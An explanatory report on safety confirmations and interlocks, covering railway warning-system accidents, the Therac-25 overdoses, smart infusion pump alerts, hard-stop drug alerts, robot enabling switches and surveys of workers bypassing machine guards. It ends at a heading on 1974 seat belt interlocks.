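Britain's worst example is the collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999. A local train that had just left Paddington station passed a red signal after its driver acknowledged the AWS warning. It hit an oncoming high-speed train, killing 31 people and injuring about 400. Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* that AWS was the only protection of its kind on the train and that it sounds the same horn for red and yellow signals. They conclude that the driver mistook the warning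 for a red signal for one for a yellow.

The driver was among the dead, so this can only be inferred, and it is only part of the explanation. A published analysis of the accident that they summarise lists the driver's inexperience, the track layout, a signaller who did not react in time and a railway that had failed to act on earlier incidents of trains passing red signals. A better warning might have prevented the accident, but so might several other changes.

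Two later cases followed the same sequence. In South Korea in 2014, a warning sounded when a train reached a stop signal. The driver acknowledged it, which kept the emergency brakes from coming on, and the train collided with another. In Queensland in 2018, the driver of a passenger train acknowledged an AWS alarm, then passed a red signal and came close to another passenger train. Australian investigators judged that the driver had almost certainly acknowledged the alarm automatically, without effectively checking the signal.

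Collections of accidents can't show how often AWS fails, because they leave out every occasion when the horn reminded a driver to brake or the system stopped a train whose driver did not respond. But they do show that the failure happens, that it can be fatal, and that it isn't limited to drivers in one country. Rad and colleagues conclude that automatic braking should depend on whether the situation is dangerous, not on whether the driver has failed to respond.

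### A simulator study that found no habituation

The best evidence on the other side is the pilot study by Ozdemir and colleagues, which the US Federal Railroad Administration funded. American locomotives have an "alerter", which sounds frequently and stops the train if the engineer (the American term for a train driver) doesn't acknowledge it. The researchers put nine engineers in a simulator for four to six hours each to see whether they would become less responsive to such sounds over time.

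The researchers used a standard technique from research on habituation. If someone's response to a familiar sound has faded, an unfamiliar sound should revive it for a while. They played two new tones at intervals along a 300-mile route, asked engineers to press a particular button whenever they heard one, and compared the engineers' responses to the alerter before and after. They treated the first engineer's session as a trial run and analysed the other eight.

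The engineers responded to 59 of the 68 new tones, or 87%. They responded to only 49 of 89 instances of a third sound, an unintended one from a researcher's laptop. Their response rate was not significantly related to workload. After analysing more than 40 hours of video, the researchers reported no evidence of habituation, though they thought tiredness might have affected some engineers.

This counts against the idea that anyone who hears the same alert for a few hours will stop responding to it, but it is much weaker evidence about a whole career. The engineers had an average of 17.5 years' experience, so their response to alerters may have faded long before the study, leaving little room for it to fade further in one session. Driving an unfamiliar route in front of cameras would also have kept them alert. Two of them said they were more attentive than at work because the surroundings were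 new.

The study also measured only whether and how quickly engineers pressed a button, which habituation seems to affect least. In Kirwan and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, participants kept pressing keys while their brain activity declined, and the driver at Ladbroke Grove also pressed the button. The failure that matters on a railway is acknowledging a warning without acting on it. To test for that, a researcher would have to include an occasional warning that required a different action and see whether engineers took it. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend that future studies observe engineers on real locomotives.

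A 2004 collision, also in the United States, suggests why an engineer's activity is poor evidence of attention. A Union Pacific crew made no attempt to stop at a red signal, and their train hit another freight train. The wreck released chlorine, and three people died. The engineer had been working the throttle and horn, which kept the alerter from sounding. Rad and colleagues describe the engineer as mentally fatigued but awake enough to keep handling the train by habit.

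### Braking that does not wait for an answer

The accident cases support the approach taken by Britain's later safeguard, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal fitted with the equipment, or approaches one much too fast, even if the driver has acknowledged a warning. This makes it closer to an interlock than to a prompt, but it protects only the places where the railway has installed it.

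TPWS often stops a train shortly after it has passed a red signal, ideally before it reaches another train's path. The number of signals passed at danger is therefore a poor measure of its benefit, since a train that stops 50 metres beyond the signal counts the same as one that carries on into a junction. Railway Consultancy's *Statistical Analysis of Driver Incidents*, which describes the firm's work for British train operators since 1999, credits TPWS with having "much reduced the potential implications" of drivers' errors. The design would lead one to expect this, but the claim is a consultant's judgement, not a measured fall in accidents.

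Introducing TPWS also caused new problems, as the former driver Peter van der Mark (2016) recalls in *Better safety, not more safety*. When engineers combined it with AWS, they made the timing stricter. Before, drivers had three to four seconds to cancel a warning, and could press the button in advance and release it when the horn sounded. Now they had 2.7 seconds, or 2 seconds on trains that ran faster than 100 mph, and pressing in advance no longer worked. His employer also told drivers not to reach for the button until the horn had started. The whole movement then took 1.6 to 1.9 seconds, so on those faster trains a driver had at most 0.4 seconds to try again if the first press failed.

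Trains began to stop for no good reason. The display didn't make clear whether AWS or TPWS had applied the brakes, and drivers blamed the unfamiliar system. They got into the habit of resetting the equipment, waiting for the brakes to release and driving on without calling the signaller. TPWS then stopped a train that had passed a red signal where a double-track line narrowed to a single track, and the driver reset and drove on as usual. Only an alert signaller with a radio prevented a head-on collision.

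Van der Mark's account is one man's recollection, written to make a case, and it doesn't count the unwanted stops. But McLeod and colleagues, after discussions with drivers, had included almost the same sequence among their twenty scenarios. In that scenario, TPWS stops a train at a red signal, and the driver assumes that AWS caused the stop, resets it and departs. Automatic braking had removed one safety-critical button press but left another, the reset. After needless stops, drivers learned to treat the reset as they had treated the horn.

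The railway responded by requiring drivers to report every intervention to the signaller before moving. The signaller can see from the signalling equipment whether the train has passed a red signal, and has no habit of pressing the reset button. The rule was expensive because delays rose steeply and Britain's penalty system made operators pay for them. It also does not help if the driver has switched the protection off. Van der Mark wrote his article after an excursion train passed a red signal and came close to another train. The excursion train's driver had isolated TPWS and had not stopped to call the signaller.

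## Medical machines that ask before delivering a dose

Operators of a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 learned to restart it much as British train drivers learned to reset their brakes after needless stops. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits, letters and government records because no official body investigated the accidents as a whole.

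Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter in its path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment in front of the beam. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened or spread the beam before it reached the patient.

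### Two weakened checks

In the original design, operators had to enter some settings twice. They set the size of the treatment field, the angle of the machine and the accessories by hand in the treatment room, then typed the same settings and the prescription at a terminal outside. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets of settings matched.

Operators complained that this took too long. Before installing the first machine, AECL changed the software to let them copy the data by pressing the return key. According to *The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, the change played a part in several of the accidents.

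Typing a value again is a check because the operator has to know it, just as the experimental railway warning required drivers to know the colour of the signal. Pressing return to copy the value removes this check, since a copied value always matches. The operator could still read the values first, but Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, calls it unrealistic to expect operators to do this carefully.

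The other check came after a fault. If the machine classed the fault as serious, it shut down until the operator reset it completely. Otherwise it paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed with the same settings, up to five times before the machine needed a full reset. The pause was a consent prompt, because the beam stayed off until the operator chose to proceed. But the prompt often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 that the operator's manual didn't explain.

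An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. "It was not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine," she said. Most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and her training had led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. A radiation therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

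### An overdose in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment. His prescription was 180 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) of electrons to the upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron, and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

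The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the screen, it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed "P", as she normally did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

The first burst had felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second one hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died of complications five months later.

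### What the prompts did and did not cause

A software fault caused the overdose. Once the program had registered the data entry as complete, one part of it set up the beam for the treatment typed first instead of the corrected one. Another part moved the turntable to the position for the corrected treatment. The patient therefore received a beam strong enough for X-rays through equipment meant for electrons.

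This happened only if the operator edited the data quickly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until he told them that speed mattered. Repetition contributed to the accident before any prompt appeared, because it had made the operator fast. The return-key shortcut made her faster, and she might have been too slow to trigger the fault if she had needed to retype each value.

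The "P" key played a smaller part. Pressing it gave the patient a second burst, but the first came when the operator turned on the beam as usual. Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room. According to Leveson and Turner, she did not press "P". He died of the overdose less than three weeks later. Even if she had been more suspicious of the pause, she could not have saved him, because the machine had already delivered the dose before it prompted her to continue.

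Reading the "Malfunction 54" message more carefully would not have helped the operator. A sheet on the machine explained it only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The screen showed a dose that was too low because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors measuring it. An attentive operator who trusted that reading had a good reason to press "P" and deliver the rest of the dose.

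The frequent malfunctions may have done further harm by making a dangerous machine seem merely unreliable. If it had rarely stopped, staff might have taken it out of service when it did. Instead, after the first Tyler accident, the hospital found the calibration within specifications and treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day.

The Therac-20, an older model, had the same software fault. New students at the University of Chicago repeatedly triggered it by editing the settings in odd ways. This blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, but injured no one because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL had relied largely on software for this protection in the Therac-25.

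According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine was safe. The eventual repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Unlike the operator, the circuit measured the radiation independently and could stop the beam before most of the dose reached the patient.

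### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets, so a misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose. Most American hospitals now use "smart" pumps, which compare the programmed dose with a drug library, a list of dose limits the hospital has chosen for each drug. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays an alert, which the nurse can override. If it exceeds a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose or cancel the infusion.

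A soft limit is a consent prompt, and a hard limit is an interlock. A nurse can bypass both by running the pump in "basic mode", which doesn't use the drug library.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. They counted a "good catch" whenever an alert led to a change in the infusion. The table also includes a soft alert for unusually large changes in the infusion rate.

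| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Share overridden | Share of all good catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override impossible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits look far more effective here, partly by definition. A nurse can't override one, so every hard-limit alert counts as a good catch, even if the patient needed the original dose. The data also don't show whether the overrides were appropriate or whether any patient came to harm.

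Soft limits looked more useful in a closer study of one hospital. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, examined three years of records from an intensive care unit for newborns. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, in the worst case by a factor of 29. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after the others. The soft limits therefore affected 13 times as many infusions as the hard limits, although many of those doses were only moderately high.

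The researchers reviewed 20 of the hard stops individually and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. They attributed the other five to nurses who had deliberately set a high rate to prime the pump (fill its tubing before use), because priming took an hour at the normal rate and the patients needed their drugs sooner. Counting every blocked dose as a prevented overdose would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

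An experiment by Trbovich and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 24 nurses in a simulated ward, where the researchers knew which infusions were wrong. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review, nurses corrected 38% of overdoses beyond the hard limit when using a traditional pump and 75% when using a smart one. But they corrected only 60% of wrong-drug errors, whichever pump they used. They caught 46% of infusions meant for another patient with the traditional pump, 58% with the smart pump and 88% with a smart pump that also had a barcode reader, which can detect that the nurse is at the wrong bed when a dose limit can't.

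The American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet concludes more narrowly from the experiment in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (2011) that smart pumps may reduce errors when hospitals combine them with barcodes or use only hard limits. This gives little support for relying mainly on soft limits to catch programming mistakes.

### When overriding is the right answer

Most overrides may still be correct. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units, in which two independent reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. These alerts came from the computer system clinicians use to order drugs, not from pumps.

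The inappropriate overrides carried much more risk. The researchers found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These rates imply about 74 such events after the roughly 450 inappropriate overrides and 55 after the roughly 2,000 appropriate ones, so fewer than a fifth of the overrides accounted for more than half of the events. Some of this difference is expected, since reviewers will tend to call an override inappropriate when the order looks dangerous.

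Repeated alerts about the same patient make serious mistakes harder to spot. In one month at the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, a single patient generated 75% of all pump alerts, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. If a patient needs an unusually high dose, the pump keeps repeating the same warning after the nurse has confirmed the dose. Prompting once, and again only if the dose changes, would remove many of these prompts, but it would also leave an initial mistake unchallenged.

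Hospitals can also revise the limits. *Optimizing IV smart pump software to reduce alerts* (Johnston, 2026) describes a project in which staff adjusted the settings for drugs with many overrides. Average alerts fell from 4.87 to 2.57, and average overrides fell from 3.35 to 1.94. Near misses fell from five to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The project spared nurses many interruptions, but based on these averages, the share of alerts overridden rose from about 69% to about 75%, so there is no sign that nurses became more willing to act on the remaining alerts.

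There is less evidence that the pumps prevent injuries than that they block large doses. In a Mexican intensive care unit, smart pumps intercepted 166 significant errors in 124,229 programmed infusions, or about one in 750. *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* reports 92 intercepted errors, about 97% of them caught by hard limits. The researchers considered the potential consequences moderate, serious or catastrophic in 49% of cases. They were judging what would have happened if neither the pump nor a person had caught the error.

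Observers who watched nurses use smart pumps found one or more errors in 60% of infusions, but harm was rare, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017). Common errors included wrong infusion rates and bypassing the pump's safeguards. Because harm is so rare, a study would need very many patients to show that a particular kind of alert reduces it.

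### A hard stop that delayed treatment

An obvious response to people overriding soft alerts is to remove the override. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises a randomised trial of this approach, which a University of Pennsylvania team began in August 2006. The trial concerned two drugs that doctors should rarely prescribe together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin.

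The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the ordering system blocked the second drug unless the clinician telephoned the pharmacist or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, the order went through and a pharmacist telephoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

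The hospital's ethics board was so sure the block would work that it at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians. After 57% of the 194 hard stops, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the group without the block. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end of the study.

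But the block also kept some patients from getting drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. In all, four of the 52 patients involved in hard stops had a treatment delayed or omitted. The researchers found no record of an infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early.

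The main result counted a clinician giving up on a drug as a success if the clinician did not reorder it within ten minutes, even when the patient urgently needed it. The researchers also didn't establish how many bleeds the block had prevented, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm.

A hard limit on an infusion pump is easier to justify when it blocks only doses that are almost never right, such as 29 times the maximum. The warfarin alert blocked a combination that was usually unwise but sometimes necessary, and the computer could not tell which patients needed it. Someone has to be able to approve such exceptions quickly. The trial's telephone line to the pharmacist was meant to allow this, but four patients still went without a drug they needed.

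## Enabling switches, resets and bypassed guards on industrial robots

A technician who programs an industrial robot from inside its fence has to keep a switch half-pressed for as long as the arm moves, and the arm stops if the grip changes. A nurse, by contrast, approves a dose with one press, and the pump then runs by itself. Factories use several physical confirmations like the robot's switch, which are harder to perform by reflex than a click. But workers often bypass safeguards that slow them down.

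Most industrial robots need no confirmation during normal production, because a fence keeps people out and an interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Confirmation matters when a person has to be inside the fence while the robot has power, for instance to teach it a new path or to see why parts keep jamming.

### A switch that stops the robot when squeezed

The technician carries a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit with an enabling switch. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*, a page from a robot manual, lists three positions for the switch. Light pressure holds it in the middle position and lets the robot's program run. If the technician lets go of the switch or squeezes it all the way down, the arm stops.

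Stopping on release protects a technician who drops the pendant or faints. The third position protects one who squeezes the switch in fright, which would keep the robot moving if the switch had only two positions. According to IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, people commonly react to unexpected danger either by releasing the switch or by holding it more tightly.

Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* refers to "studies and anecdotal information" that many people grip more tightly when in danger. In *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues argue for the third position on ergonomic grounds. Laboratory research has also found that people instinctively tighten their grip when an object unexpectedly slides from between their fingers, although this differs from a robot arm swinging towards them.

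IDEC sells these switches, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But the design doesn't depend on how many people squeeze and how many let go, because either action stops the robot. It fails if someone freezes with the button still half-pressed.

The enabling switch works as a confirmation prompt that the technician must answer continuously. Approval lasts only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position, so nobody can approve a movement and then walk away from it. Holding that position also takes more control than clicking. With practice, though, technicians can do it while thinking about something else, and the switch, like the AWS button in a train, cannot detect where they are looking.

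The switch also can't detect danger to a colleague on the far side of the arm. B-Command's *Enabling switch in the HRC* therefore says that everyone working in the danger zone must carry one.

### Slow movement, two hands and a distant reset

A machine with hold-to-run control moves only while someone holds the control down. If the person turns to something else and lets go, the machine stops. ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces a 2003 machinery standard on work done with a guard open, such as setting, cleaning and fault-finding. The standard allowed dangerous parts to move only while someone kept pressing an enabling device, a hold-to-run control or a two-hand control.

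Reduced speed gives the person time to react. The usual limit for an industrial robot in manual mode is 250 millimetres per second. If a technician takes half a second to notice a wrong movement and let go of the enabling switch, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres before it starts to brake. At two metres per second it would travel a metre, which may be further than the gap between the technician and the nearest wall.

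*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a test with nine people aged 20 to 30. A robot arm moved unexpectedly at various slow speeds, and the researchers measured how far it ran past its expected stopping point before the person pressed a stop button, and how often people failed to respond. Young adults watching for a fault in an experiment are likely to react faster than a technician making the twentieth adjustment of an afternoon, so a distance that is safe for them may be too short for the technician.

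Two-hand control is common on presses. The operator has to press two buttons, placed too far apart for one hand, at nearly the same time and hold them down during the dangerous movement. This keeps both hands out of the machine even when the operator isn't paying attention, but it does not protect a colleague who reaches in from the side.

The manual reset addresses the risk involving that colleague. After someone has stopped the robot by opening the gate, closing the gate should not be enough to restart it. Someone should have to press a reset button first, then start the robot with a separate control. The reset button should be outside the fence, out of reach of anyone inside, and in a place where the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone.

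Resetting the robot takes more deliberate effort than clicking "OK" because the operator has to walk to a place where they could see a trapped colleague. As with BMW's glance at the mirror, confirming the action includes part of the check. But the operator can still press the button without looking, and a large machine can hide someone crouching behind it.

A trapped key gives stronger protection. To open the gate, a worker must remove a key from the controls, and the machine can't restart until the key is back. A worker who keeps the key doesn't have to rely on anyone else to check that the area is clear before a restart. ISO added specific requirements for trapped-key devices to the third edition of ISO 14119, its standard for interlocks on guards.

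### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) published the latest revision in two parts. Experts from more than 20 countries spent nearly eight years on it, according to IDEC (2026).

The standard keeps the established three-position enabling switch and reduced speed for manual work inside the fence. It also covers mode selection. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and each position should allow only one control mode. A technician who takes the key inside can keep a colleague from switching the robot to automatic.

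The 2025 edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is a protective task that the control system must perform reliably, such as stopping the arm when someone opens the gate. The robot can do this without waiting for a person to notice the danger.

Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, often without a fence. They rely on limits to their speed and force, or on sensors that slow or stop them near a person. The 2025 edition includes the rules for these robots, which ISO had previously published as a separate technical specification.

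On Universal Robots' arms, the enabling button works only in manual mode. In automatic mode, the arm moves without anyone holding the button, even with a worker at the same bench. This is sensible because someone assembling parts with both hands can't also hold a button. But the worker then depends on the arm's safety limits, and a limit that makes a padded arm harmless may be far too high if the arm is holding a blade.

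### What people were doing when robots hurt them

Accident records suggest that many people get hurt while fixing a production problem. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in a national census of fatal injuries. In 32 cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, 12 of them during unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

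*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but typically when workers were doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

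Neither analysis counts teaching or restarting separately, but Layne describes an automatic forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Lee and colleagues list "random operation by others" as the direct cause of 13 of the Korean accidents. A well-placed reset or a key kept in the worker's pocket should prevent that kind of error.

These figures don't show how dangerous each task is per hour. Maintenance takes much less time than production, so its share of deaths suggests a high hourly risk, but neither analysis measured the hours. The categories also don't show whether an enabling switch was in use. Most of the cases Layne describes involve people near a robot they had not shut down, and an enabling switch can't protect someone who enters while the robot is still in automatic mode.

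*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that the back end of a robot pinned a 34-year-old man against a "safety pole" in July 1984. He had operated die-casting machines for 15 years, and many colleagues considered him among the most adept at working with the plant's two robots. According to CDC (1985), the barrier around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. The workers also did not seem to have recognised that the moving robot could crush someone against the fixed pole, so if a prompt had asked the man whether he was safe, he might well have sincerely answered yes.

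Less serious injuries follow a different pattern. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. About a fifth of all the claims were for overexertion or similar strains, such as a sore back from loading parts. In 19% of claims the robot had no power and wasn't moving by itself, so there was no such movement for a confirmation device to prevent.

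Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, a category that includes applications such as welding and material handling in which a person worked with a robot. The records start in 2001, long before modern collaborative robots were common, so the figure doesn't mean that those robots caused three-quarters of the injuries. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but the study can't separate the effect of the standards from that of better machines or changes in employment.

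The most severe injuries are a reason not to rely on workers' reactions. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, including many finger amputations. The paper calls for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

### How many guards workers bypass

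Workers can defeat a gate interlock by pushing a spare actuator (the part normally mounted on the gate) into its switch, so the machine registers the gate as closed while it is open. In 2006, a predecessor of DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published the best-known study of the practice. People often cite its finding that workers had defeated about 37% of protective devices.

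The figure is an estimate, not a count. The researchers asked 940 people connected with metalworking firms what share of protective devices workers had defeated, temporarily or permanently, and the average answer was just under 37%. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. The specialists employed by firms gave a lower estimate, just under a third. Pilz (2011), a maker of safety equipment, wrote that the study had found manipulation on almost 37% of the machines "examined", which makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

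A later survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, produced a lower estimate but asked a different question.

| | 2006 study | Survey of 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | Many |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices defeated | Share of machines with a defeated device |
| Average estimate | Just under 37% | 27.2% |

In the later survey, 57% of respondents thought that workers bypassed safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 19% thought they did so on more. This is some evidence of improvement, but the two headline figures can't establish it. The respondents may also differ from safety staff in general, because DGUV recruited them partly at safety fairs and through social media.

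Workers defeat some types of safeguard much more often than others. About 45% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, compared with 15% for devices that don't physically block the way, such as light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the difference to workers generally finding these devices less disruptive. Workers lose time at a door whenever they need to get in, while a light barrier doesn't delay them until they cross it.

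### Why they do it

For the 2006 study, inspectors also recorded 202 actual bypasses that they found or heard about during factory visits. These cases over-represent bypasses that are easy to see, but they show the reasons for bypassing much more clearly.

Workers defeated devices mostly to work faster or see better. About a quarter said that doing so sped up the work or raised output, and a similar share wanted a better view of the process. Only 3% saw it as a sporting challenge. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases workers didn't have to make or buy a special tool.

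The workers also rated the danger low, at an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers attribute the difference to experience, since someone who has reached past an open guard many times without injury comes to believe that nothing will happen. This resembles habituation to a warning, except that the worker has become used to the danger itself.

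Workers often left the bypass in place when they no longer needed it. Of the devices they had defeated for a special task, 69% remained defeated during automatic operation. Accidents had happened at 27 of the 202 machines and near misses at another 13, assuming no machine had more than one of these events. The researchers warn that the bypass was not necessarily the only cause.

### Measuring the temptation

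ISO 14119 requires designers to deal with both the incentive to defeat an interlock and the ease of doing so. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes a four-step process. The designer first applies the basic rules for choosing and fitting the device, then checks whether workers would have a reason to defeat it. If they would, the designer tries to remove that reason. If some incentive remains, the designer makes the device harder to defeat.

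An annex that DIN, the German standards body, lists as "Motivation to defeat interlocking device" helps with the second step. For each job people do on the machine, such as setting up, changing tools or clearing faults, the designer asks whether an operating mode allows it, whether a worker can do it with the safeguard active, and what the worker would gain by defeating the safeguard. Gains include speed, a better view and less effort.

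Suppose parts jam 12 times per shift in a robot cell (the jam count and clearing times here are invented). With the guard working, the operator needs 90 seconds to wait for the robot to stop, open the gate, remove the part, close the gate, walk to the reset and restart the cycle. With a spare actuator in the switch, the operator can reach in while the robot pauses and clear the jam in 20 seconds. The bypass saves 70 seconds per jam, or 14 minutes per shift. If it takes 12 minutes to set up, as in the average German case, it saves more time than that within the first shift.

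The designer could make the robot stop immediately and resume where it left off, and put the gate and reset closer together, as long as the operator at the reset can still see the whole cell. Suppose these changes cut the time to clear a jam safely to 35 seconds. The bypass would then save only three minutes per shift, and it would take four shifts to recover the time spent setting it up. Also preventing half the jams would double the recovery time to eight shifts.

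The incentive is now much smaller, but it remains because the operator sets up the bypass once and benefits every day. The standard therefore also includes a step to make defeat harder, for instance by hiding the switch or using a coded actuator that an ordinary spare can't replace. On its own, this step would make the bypass more difficult but leave the operator with the same 14 minutes to gain from it.

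Some jobs can't be done with the guard closed, however quickly the gate opens. A setter may need to watch a tool touch the metal, and the obvious solution is a mode that allows this at low speed with an enabling switch. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to the earlier standard that alternative operating modes can avoid the "temptation" to defeat a device. The enabling switch thus also helps keep workers from defeating the gate interlock, because it gives them a legitimate way to get close to the moving machine.

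### Misconduct or bad design

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often "access to dangerous places or parts". They trace such access to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines, which individual operators rarely control. "Unsafe behaviour" describes the last thing that happened before the injury and doesn't establish who could most easily have prevented it.

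Pilz, however, says that the German study traced the reasons for at least half of all cases to design departments. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise argues that people often defeat safeguards because there is no safe way to set up the machine or find faults. The 202 cases partly support this. Among the machines on which workers had defeated a device for automatic operation or setting up, about 30 to 40% had no safe way to do the job without a bypass. The rest apparently had one, though it may have been slow or awkward.

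If operators bypass a guard that makes their job impossible, the designer is mainly at fault, and punishing the operators will only encourage them to hide it. Blaming them is more reasonable when a safe method exists and takes a few extra seconds. Even then, a safeguard may not work in practice if many people reject it, as carmakers found with seat belt interlocks in the United States.

Managers and manufacturers share responsibility. In the later DGUV survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of a bypass, and 21% said a manufacturer's own staff had defeated a device during installation or service. In the 2006 cases, 14% of respondents said the firm expected operators to bypass devices. More than half of the firms had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when buying the machine.

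In firms whose managers had tolerated a bypass, safety devices were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in firms whose managers had not. An accident caused by a bypass was reported at 36.8% of the first group and 17.9% of the second. Firm size may explain part of this, because small firms tolerated bypasses more often and also had more of them. In addition, the same people answered the questions about tolerance and accidents, and someone who knows about an accident is more likely to know what the managers had tolerated.

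A bypass also affects other people who use the machine. Respondents to the later survey estimated that 10% of machines had a permanently defeated device. In the 2006 cases, 5% of operators did not know that their machine had a defeated device. These operators had not chosen to trade safety for speed, and could reasonably have assumed that opening the gate would stop the machine.

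## Seat belt interlocks and switched-off warnings: how much friction drivers accept

In 1973, American carmakers began selling cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many drivers bypassed the device, as factory workers do with gate interlocks. Congress ended the requirement about fourteen months after it began.

Seat belt interlocks and lane or speed warnings are relevant here because researchers have measured both how many drivers tolerate them and how much good they do. They differ from confirmation prompts, which let the driver approve or reject a manoeuvre that the car plans to make. An interlock makes wearing a seat belt a condition of driving, and a warning alerts the driver to a mistake.

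### The 1974 interlock

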